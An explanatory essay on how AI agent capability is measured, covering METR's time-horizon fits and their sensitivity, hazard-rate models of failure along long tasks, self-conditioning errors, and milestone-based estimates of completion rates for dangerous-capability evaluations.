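In one test, METR changed Opus 4.6's record to show a pass on every run of every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one.

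This happens because the fitting procedure penalises the curve by −ln(probability) for every outcome, using the probability the curve gave that outcome. A failure on a task where the curve gave even odds adds 0.69 to the penalty. A failure where it gave a 99.9% probability of success adds 6.9, ten times as much. Agents do occasionally fail very easy tasks, so the best-fitting curve is flatter and predicts fewer near-certain successes. A flatter curve also falls more slowly for long tasks, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. The data include too few long tasks to offset this shift.

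Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell. Both horizons come from one curve with two adjustable values, so they are not independent measurements. METR had already warned in a January 2026 note that better results on very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, even though the agent has not got worse at anything.

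The other large change came from removing the tasks that METR had made public, about 15% of the suite. For most models this moved the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%. For Opus 4.6 it cut the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench.

| Public RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 pass rate | Claude Opus 4.6 pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to chat | 0% | 100% |
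| Get a model to solve programming contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a large training run | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a corrupted model | 50% | 100% |

METR favours the explanation that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation problems like the RE-Bench tasks. The model could instead have seen the tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

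Even if the passes were genuine, the size of the jump was not well established. METR's estimate for GPT-5.2 was about six hours. If removing the public tasks changed that estimate by no more than the usual 10%, the estimate for Opus 4.6 would be 1.1 to 1.3 times as long, instead of twice as long. These four tasks also have continuous scores that METR converts to pass or fail at a fixed mark, so the threshold effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described may have exaggerated the jump.

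### Noise in the human times

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times probably include many whose times are too high, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to rank among the longest. This would exaggerate the horizons of the strongest agents.

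METR tried two corrections. The first treated every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. For the second, METR added increasing amounts of artificial noise to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon without noise. This gave 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. The extrapolation is uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contain left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and raised it by 150% in others.

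Another bias works in the opposite direction. If a person gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR leaves the attempt out of its calculation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the failed attempts included, and horizons rose by 28 to 47%. METR excludes these attempts because many testers failed for reasons that don't apply to agents, such as boredom or a payment scheme that encouraged them to guess early and move on.

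The horizon of a single recent model is therefore known only to within about a factor of two in either direction, and less precisely when it is close to the length of the longest tasks. METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. According to METR's note of January 2026, measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no mistakes in them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, so every agent would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

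### Does the curve create the exponential trend?

METR's chart of time horizons against release dates shows exponential growth. Because the fitted curve uses the logarithm of task length, the exponential might seem to come from the mathematics rather than from the agents.

The rise in time horizons can't come from the fit alone. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates play no part in the fit. METR estimates each agent's horizon separately, and the formula for GPT-5 includes nothing about GPT-4. If agents had stopped improving in 2023, the same procedure would have produced a flat line. Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to the logarithm of the horizons only after estimating them, and found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249. They also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which fitted the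 horizons poorly.

METR has also estimated horizons without the S-shaped curve. One method averages the agent's completion rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length and finds the length at which this average crosses 50%. Others fit short straight lines to nearby tasks, or a flexible curve whose only constraint is that it must fall as tasks get longer. Across all the reasonable methods METR tried, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the horizons of most other models varied less.

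A factor of 1.5 is about 0.6 of a doubling. Lee gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is about 7.5 doublings in 35 months. The choice of curve could shift the end of that trend by a few months, but it couldn't have produced the rise.

The trend is also better established than any one horizon because many errors affect all agents alike. If METR's human times were all double the true values, every horizon would be doubled too, and the doubling time wouldn't change. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

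Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, and METR accepts in its January note that a consistent error in those estimates could distort its estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 6 hours and the figure for GPT-4 were right, the horizon would have doubled 6.5 times over those 35 months instead of 7.5, and the average doubling time would be 5.4 months instead of 4.7. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, which can't be determined from the published data.

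None of this determines whether growth will stay exponential. The January note mentions a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project in which changing one assumption about how quickly successive doublings get easier can shift the predicted arrival of an automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Historical horizons provide little evidence about the right value for that assumption.

### Equal multiples of length can be unequal in difficulty

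A more serious version of the objection concerns the scale rather than the fit. On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. These increases represent equal progress only if difficulty for an agent rises evenly with the logarithm of human time.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They began with a version of METR's curve in which all agents share the same slope. METR had found that this version predicted results on unseen task families better than one with a separate slope for each agent. They then replaced the straight-line relationship with a flexible one:

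ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂ t)

where p is the completion rate, a is the agent's ability, and f is a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces, which all agents share. The spline can bend wherever the data require, but it can't fall, so longer tasks never count as easier on average.

Their second model comes from item-response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. Each task gets its own difficulty:

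task difficulty = f(log₂ t) + effect of its family + effect of the task itself

The model now allows two tasks that each take people an hour to differ in how hard they are for agents. It also accounts for the fact that repeated runs on the same task tend to give similar results.

In both models, f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For the agents in this study, a 30-minute task was not much harder than a 2-minute one. Moving a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

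In a flat region, a small gain in ability can produce a large jump in the time horizon. Suppose, with invented figures, that difficulty rises by 0.2 units between 3 and 30 minutes and by 1 unit between 30 minutes and 5 hours. An agent that gains 0.2 units of ability with each release would go from 3 to 30 minutes in one release, then take five more to reach 5 hours. Its ability would rise steadily, but its time horizon would jump and then grow more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues made the same criticism of pass/fail metrics, and it applies to METR's measure wherever human time is a poor guide to difficulty.

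The way METR timed people may explain part of the flat region. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That overhead makes an easy task longer for a person without making it much harder for an agent.

Both of Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted results on held-out task families better than the shared-slope version did, under all twelve combinations of scoring rule and weighting they used. Most of the improvement came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest agents, the methods gave almost the same curves. The results therefore barely change the horizons of recent models, but they weaken any conclusion drawn from the exact pace of progress in 2023 and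 2024.

They also plotted the agents' abilities without converting them to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from their own model did. Ability, measured by how an agent does across the whole suite, has risen at a fairly steady rate. Expressing it in minutes turns this steady growth into exponential growth, because difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time over most of the range. That relationship was found in these tasks, not assumed, since the spline could have fitted a different one. But it may not hold for tasks that take several days or weeks. If f turns flat or steep again there, horizons could leap or stall while ability keeps rising as before.

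### Tasks outside the suite

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that they are too contrived to show what agents could do at work, and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. Kwa and colleagues had already tested part of the first objection. They rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or mistakes that can't be undone. Among tasks of the same length, each additional kind lowered the completion rate by about eight percentage points. Agents improved at a similar rate on the messier and the cleaner tasks, which suggests that messiness shortens the horizon without changing how fast it grows. However, none of the tasks was very messy. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score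 at least 9.

The kind of work matters even more. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. An agent's time horizon therefore depends on the collection of tasks used to measure it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough comparison with real work. It estimates how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

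METR's formula can convert these figures into horizons if we treat all tasks in a group as having the same length, the group's geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. It doubled roughly every five months, close to the pace on METR's suite, but the October figure is less than a fifth of the 12 hours that METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. These numbers are rough because the fit has two unknowns and only two groups of tasks, which leaves no data to check it against.

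Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same kind of data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice. He is right about the current level of ability, at least for OpenAI's research. He also argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. The rough fit above also suggests slow growth, with the 80% horizon rising only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. But both values are far below the length of the shortest tasks in the data, and small changes in the completion rates would change them a lot. The data are therefore better evidence that real research tasks are harder than METR's than that progress on them is slow.

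In November 2026, METR extended its tests with new evaluations of skills that matter for AI research, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Agents did worse where success depends on judgment. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. When every attempt fails, pooling pass/fail results can't show whether newer models came closer to a useful design; only a closer look at the designs could.

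## Whether agents fail at a steady rate along a task

The p^n argument assumes that each step of a long task carries the same small, independent chance of failure. If agents fail this way, steady improvement in how reliably they complete each step can be enough to explain a jump in the completion rate. If they mostly fail because a task contains something they can't do, making fewer random slips won't help, and a sudden completion needs another explanation.

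The disputed quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that an agent makes a fatal error in the next stretch of a task if it has made none so far. This rate could stay constant, fall as the agent gets past the difficult parts, or rise as the work becomes harder to keep track of.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard is roughly constant for each minute a person would need. An agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, and the half-life is METR's 50% time horizon, h:

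completion rate = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent fails at a steady rate and completes 50% of one-hour tasks, it should complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the half-life, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The exponential fitted some agents better than METR's own curve and others worse, and it has one adjustable value where METR's curve has two. Ord judged the fits by eye and called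 the result suggestive.

The human results did not fit a constant hazard. METR's human testers completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better than agents at repairing their mistakes. Ord also gave a less interesting explanation, that the results combine people of different ability, and an average of several exponential curves falls more slowly than a single one. He adds in a footnote that the same thing could happen to an agent's curve if some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

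### A hazard that seems to decline

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out or that mostly fail when new. It adds one number to Ord's formula, the shape κ:

completion rate = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The hazard is constant when κ = 1, rises when κ is above 1, and falls when κ is below 1. A falling hazard means that the longer a run has lasted without a fatal error, the less likely one is in the next stretch. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows the effect of κ on three curves that all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

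| Task length | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower κ means more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones. If the middle curve describes a single run, an agent that has survived the first hour has a 70% chance of surviving the second, compared with 50% under a constant hazard.

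Hamilton's refit changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord acknowledged that a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but found it convincing that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He also noted that κ had hardly changed as models improved. Progress had come from a lower hazard at every point along the curve. Halving a constant hazard doubles every horizon, but halving the hazard at every point when κ = 0.6 multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2.

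The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. If an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour, its 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant hazard, 18 seconds under METR's curve with the previous section's slope of 0.6 per doubling, and 3 seconds under a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. Ord reports a wider gap for the curves Hamilton fitted, where the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's.

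The data can't settle this, because the two curves nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the evidence is. METR's curve fits slightly better overall. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible to him before seeing the data, but he concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised would do better to test the agent on many tasks of the relevant length than to extrapolate from its 50% horizon.

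### How a mixture of tasks imitates a declining hazard

Hamilton's curve, like METR's, compares different tasks, each with a single length. The hazard can therefore fall as task length increases even if it doesn't fall during any individual task.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a constant hazard on each kind, with a half-life of four hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones. The last column shows what a single constant hazard would predict from the overall result at one hour.

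| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Single constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 25% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 9% |
| 8 hours | 25% | almost 0 | 13% | 0.8% |

The agent's hazard stays constant during each task, but someone who saw only the combined results for all tasks would conclude that it falls as the agent works. The agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so almost all its successes at four and eight hours are on easy ones, where its hazard was low from the start.

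*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) generalizes Ord's footnote. If METR's curve has a slope β of 1 or less (in natural logarithms), some mixture of constant hazards reproduces it exactly. This condition holds whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. The agent with a four-hour horizon in the previous section meets it, with a slope of 0.87.

The hazard within a task could even be rising. If a task's difficulty multiplies its hazard by some factor, mixing tasks of different difficulty can make the hazard appear to fall but not to rise. A fitted Weibull κ of 0.6 is therefore only a lower limit on the κ within the tasks. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and widely varying difficulty, a Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53, lower than Hamilton found for the leading models.

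The curve in Hamilton's refit fits constant, falling and rising hazards equally well. The refit therefore doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work through a task, and it doesn't support Ord's original model either.

### What a second run adds

Repeated runs provide information that the curve does not. If the hazard on a task is constant, the chance of passing it in both of two runs (pass^2) equals the chance of passing one task of the same kind that is twice as long. This remains true after averaging over any mixture of easy and hard tasks. In the example above, pass^2 at one hour is (0.84² + 0.25²) / 2, or 38%, the same as the completion rate at two hours.

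When the hazard changes within a task, a different multiple replaces the factor of two:

pass^2 at length t = completion rate at length 2^(1/κ) × t

where κ is now the shape within each task. To see why, square the Weibull formula. This doubles the exponent (t/h)^κ, and so does multiplying t by 2^(1/κ). With κ = 0.6, a second success is as demanding as a task 3.2 times as long, and with κ = 2, as one 1.4 times as long. If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails the others, the second run adds no difficulty at all, which corresponds to an infinite κ.

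Zhao applied this to METR's two public sets of results. In the earlier set, five models had horizons of at least 100 minutes, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For these models, requiring a second success lowered the chance of success as much as making the tasks 18 to 35% longer. Under a constant hazard, the figure would be 100%. All five 95% confidence intervals were entirely within the range for rising hazards. In the main analyses, no model in either set had an interval entirely within the range for falling hazards, which Zhao describes as a failure to detect them rather than as evidence against them.

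The results from the newer set are less clear. With all tasks included, nine of the ten leading models had intervals in the rising range. When Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed with people, none did. Errors in the human times or a change in the mix of tasks could be responsible, but Zhao could not establish either.

The results also depend on conditions that nobody can verify from METR's data. One is that runs of the same task are independent. If runs launched together share a broken server, they will fail together, and the method would wrongly show a rising hazard. For the five models, Zhao avoids part of this problem by comparing only runs started at different times, but a fault that lasts across batches would still distort the figures. Another condition is that difficulty varies as much among long tasks as among short ones.

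The least certain condition is that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one. Without it, the result means only that, across tasks of the same relative difficulty, an agent's chance of failing grows faster than the time a human needs. This could be because mistakes accumulate during long runs, or because long tasks contain harder parts from the beginning. METR's data fit both explanations.

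### Tasks within reach and tasks out of reach

Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the agent either passed every time or failed every time. They had expected about 60%, assuming that runs are independent and that an agent's chance of success depends only on how long the task takes people. This difference may explain why the estimates look like rising hazards.

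The expected share is already high because many tasks are far from the agent's horizon. Six independent runs all agree 74% of the time when the chance of success is 95%, but only 3% of the time when it is 50%. The extra agreement can arise without one run influencing another, if two tasks that both take people an hour differ so much for the agent that its chance of success is close to 0 on one and close to 1 on the other.

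GPT-5's results are a poor match for a single constant hazard rate. Under that model, an agent with a half-life of four hours should complete every task from about 36 minutes to 13 hours long between 10% and 90% of the time, so repeated runs of the same task should often have different results. But GPT-5 had the same result every time on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon.

If a task is one that an agent either can or can't do, its completion rate can jump suddenly without random errors compounding. Suppose the agent in the sprint task fails at the coverage script in every run because it can't work out how to install a missing program. Making fewer mistakes elsewhere won't change its score. If the next model can install the program and do the rest without trouble, the completion rate goes from 0% to nearly 100%.

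The two models differ in one skill, which one of them lacks. Neither their completion rates nor their checkpoint scores show whether that skill improved gradually or suddenly.

An agent can fail every run even if no such obstacle exists. The agent in the earlier example, with an 80% chance of success at each of 32 steps, would fail all six runs more than 99% of the time through random slips alone. Where the runs fail is more informative than how many fail, because random slips would end them at many different steps, while a missing skill would end them all at the same one.

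### Errors counted one step at a time

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the step success rate stays constant on a task with no such obstacles. They gave language models a list of common English words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list. The models were from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters.

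All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Per-turn accuracy fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so the fall was not just the result of an early mistake being carried forward.

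The two likely causes were the growing length of the conversation and the mistakes already in it, which might have led the models to make more. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the record contained no errors, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will add more errors to a record full of them. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they too became less accurate when it contained errors.

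Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because they don't have access to their earlier reasoning and didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Telling a model to check its previous work was much less effective, partly because the checking introduced new errors.

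Self-conditioning, in which an agent's mistakes make it more error-prone, affects the hazard rate only if the agent can survive its first mistake. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error when none has occurred yet, so if the first mistake ruins the task, later errors can't lower the completion rate. Accuracy also falls as a task goes on when the agent has made no mistakes, and that fall raises the hazard rate even if the first mistake is fatal. On most agent tasks, though, small mistakes are repairable, so self-conditioning also raises the hazard rate by making a fatal mistake more likely.

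Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows that whether the failure rate stays steady can differ between parts of the same task. For each of 400 records, a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to update a counter, add two numbers and say whether the record's code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in addition stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step, although the data can't rule out a moderate rise. The failure rate for recognising repeated codes rose about sixfold, from 0.19% per step in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second.

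The second half was also harder. It was the only half in which the model had to recognise codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and the model had more codes to confuse with new ones. It got no worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. The hazard can therefore rise because the later steps of a task are harder, without any general decline in the model.

Serval also replaced the counter in the model's record with a value ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct value, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

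### Whole tasks at different lengths

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against independent errors. It tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on the same kinds of problem at many lengths, without tools. In the simplest, the model replaces each letter of a string with the next one in the alphabet, so each letter is a separate, equally hard step. The others were adding long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics.

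Under p^n, the logarithm of accuracy falls in a straight line as problems get longer. Hou and colleagues rejected this for all 19 combinations of model and problem type that they fitted. Accuracy stayed high up to some length and then collapsed, at between 7 and 344 steps depending on the model and the problem. One formula that fits is

accuracy = exp(−e × N × a^(N−1))

where N is the number of steps, e is the error rate for a single step and a is slightly more than 1. Suppose e is 0.001 and a is 1.02. Accuracy is then 88% at 50 steps, 49% at 100 and practically zero at 200. If errors were independent, with a = 1, it would still be 82% at 200.

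Several other formulas fit about as well, so the collapse is better established than its exact shape. In this formula, the error rate depends on the length of the whole problem, and Hou and colleagues compared only complete answers. Their result therefore doesn't show whether models make more errors towards the end of a long string or throughout it.

Agents with tools sometimes complete fewer long tasks than a steady rate of independent errors would predict, and sometimes more. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten models over 23,392 runs on tasks of increasing length. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have completed 0.758^4, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. In *APIFlow-Bench*, agents completed chains of 20 subtasks more often than independent errors would predict.

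*Beyond pass@1* attributes the shortfall to agents that persist in a mistake instead of recovering. That can't be the whole explanation, because the prediction of 33% already assumes agents never recover. To do worse than predicted, they must make their first fatal mistake more often per step on long tasks. In the same data, DeepSeek V3's rate of early failure rose from 2% on short tasks to 11% on the longest, even though it was one of the strongest models. An agent that fails early has not had time to accumulate errors, so the longest tasks were probably harder from the start.

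There is better evidence that one error leads to another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that when an agent makes a tool call that departs from the usual path, its next call is 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too, after allowing for differences between models and tasks. In an early coding agent based on GPT-4, edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Difficult tasks cause more failed edits, so this drop probably exaggerates the effect.

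Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating the same useless search. They caution that whether a particular step in such a run was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

### An experiment that would decide

To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to set one task at several lengths, run each version many times and score every step. Zhao proposes nested versions, each of which begins with all of the next shorter one. The sprint task could end after the messages, the coverage script or the revised report. Adding more sprints in the same project would extend it further.

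The explanations predict different results:

- If the hazard is constant, failures are scattered along the task, and a version twice as long has the square of the completion rate.
- If agents lose track of long work, the same kind of step goes wrong more often in the fourth sprint than in the first.
- If the task contains an obstacle, nearly all runs that fail do so at the same step, and the completion rate drops only in versions that include that step.
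- If agents are less careful whenever they know that a task is long, even the first few steps go worse in the longer versions.

The last of these is why the researcher needs both the different lengths and the step-by-step scores. Hou and colleagues varied the length but scored only whole answers, while Serval scored every step but did not compare different lengths. To measure recovery as well, the researcher could insert a mistake partway through some runs, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals, and see how often the agent corrects it.

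None of these experiments used a current agent on realistic work with tools. Such a test would need many runs, because enough of them must reach the late steps to measure failure there. If half the runs fail in each sprint, only 10 of 160 are left after the fourth. Starting some runs from a correct copy of the work at a later stage would provide more data on the late steps. Comparing them with runs that got there unaided would show how much an agent's own history affects its hazard.

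## Whether partial progress gives warning of the first completion

An agent can fail a task every time and still get further with each release. A laboratory could prepare for a dangerous ability before any agent displays it if failed runs showed how close an agent was to finishing, but an agent that reliably gets halfway may be one release from finishing or may be about to reach a step it can't do at all. Researchers have tried to estimate an agent's chance of completing a whole task by testing each part separately. Simulated cyberattacks run by the UK government also give some idea of how much warning the progress made in failed runs would have provided.

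### Testing each part of the task

Phuong and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). It assumes that an agent can complete the task only by passing a list of checkpoints in a fixed order. The evaluator starts the agent from a state in which all the earlier checkpoints are complete, runs it several times and records how often it passes the next one. After doing this for every checkpoint, the evaluator multiplies the results:

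completion rate = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 2) × … × P(n | n − 1)

Here P(3 | 2) is the share of runs that pass checkpoint 3 when they start with checkpoint 2 complete.

Suppose an agent passes each of four checkpoints 30% of the time, independently of the others. It would then complete the task in 0.3^4 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%, of full runs, so an evaluator would need about 123 runs on average to see one completion. A laboratory that does only 30 full runs has a 78% chance of seeing none, in which case the usual 95% upper bound on the true rate would be 9.5%.

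If each checkpoint is about a quarter of the work, the same laboratory could instead run the agent 30 times at each of the four. Nine successes at each would give an estimated completion rate of 0.8%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.3% to 2.4%. This is much more precise than the estimate from 30 full runs, because most full runs end early. Only 2.7% reach the fourth checkpoint, so 30 full runs would include about one attempt at it.

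### Routes that the checkpoints leave out

Højmark and colleagues prove that splitting up a task in this way almost always reduces the random error in the estimate. They also used ten tasks to test whether the estimates are right. They chose tasks in which each part depended on the result of the one before, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The agents had to run commands, write Python and solve problems in logic and mathematics. GPT-4o did most of the tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo did the easier ones. The researchers ran every task 100 times from the start and 100 times from each checkpoint.

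The milestone estimates were good when a full run had to submit the right value at every checkpoint, in order, as well as the right final answer. The true completion rate then fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on only one task. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were consistently too low, and the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks.

The estimates were too low because agents can finish by routes the checkpoints don't cover. In a crossword, it doesn't matter which word the agent fills in first. An agent can also skip a checkpoint or guess its way past it. In one of the tasks, a later part had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had got the earlier parts wrong still had a one-in-twelve chance of guessing the right one. In another, the agent worked in marathons per hour when the checkpoint used kilometres per hour.

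The size of the error depends on how much of the task the agent can skip. If the agent in the earlier example can skip one of its four checkpoints, its true completion rate is 0.3^3, or 2.7%, more than three times the estimate. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow with more complex tasks. Someone debugging a large program can usually start in several places, and any fixed list of checkpoints leaves out most of these starting points.

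A laboratory that overestimates a dangerous ability may add safeguards before it needs them, while one that underestimates it may release the model without them. Repeated attempts make an underestimate more serious. Over 50 independent runs, an agent with a completion rate of 0.8% has about a 33% chance of at least one success, compared with 75% for an agent with a rate of 2.7%.

The prepared starting states can make the estimate too low or too high. On the one task that the method got wrong even under strict scoring, only seven of 100 runs had passed the first checkpoint, all with poor solutions. Starting the next part from those solutions made the estimate too low. Starting it from a solution written by a person made the estimate too high, at 4.3% when the true rate was 1%.

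Phuong and colleagues also proposed a fallback, called expert best-of-N, for tasks in which an agent can't get past some checkpoint. At each step, the evaluator samples N possible next actions and ranks them by the probability that the model assigns to them. A human expert then picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks number i on the list, that step multiplies the estimated completion rate by

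1 / (i × (i + 1))

which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. An agent whose top-ranked action is right at all ten steps of a task therefore gets an estimate of (1/2)^10, or 0.1%, even if it would complete the task every time. In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, these estimates were also consistently too low, and they had little relation to the real completion rates.

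### What forty failures can rule out

Sometimes an agent doesn't pass any checkpoint, so there are no pass rates above zero to multiply. Phuong and colleagues found this when they tested two early Gemini models on implementing a research paper, a task with four checkpoints. Each model failed all ten unaided runs at every checkpoint. From each model's forty failures, they calculated an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on its chance of completing the task in a single full run.

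An attacker would not stop after one run. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask what can be inferred from the same forty failures about a long series of attempts, each at one checkpoint. They find that the answer depends mostly on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. An agent that returns to the beginning after every failure needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs only four in total.

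The calculation goes as follows, with a target of at most a 1% chance of completion at 97.5% confidence.

1. An agent that passes each checkpoint 8.8% of the time would fail forty times in a row with probability 0.912^40, or 2.5%. If all four checkpoints have the same success rate, which is the worst case for the two bounds below, the record therefore rules out anything above 8.8%.
2. The chance of four successes in a row is then 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. In B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a run could begin, so the risk is at most (B − 3) × 0.088^4. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.
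3. If the agent keeps its progress, the risk is the chance of at least four successes among B attempts. That is about 0.8% for ten attempts and 1.2% for eleven, so the record certifies only ten.

A more detailed computer search raises the 169 to 185. The gap between 169 and ten matters because in many dangerous tasks an agent can keep at least some of its progress after a failure. For example, an intruder usually still has a stolen password after the next action fails.

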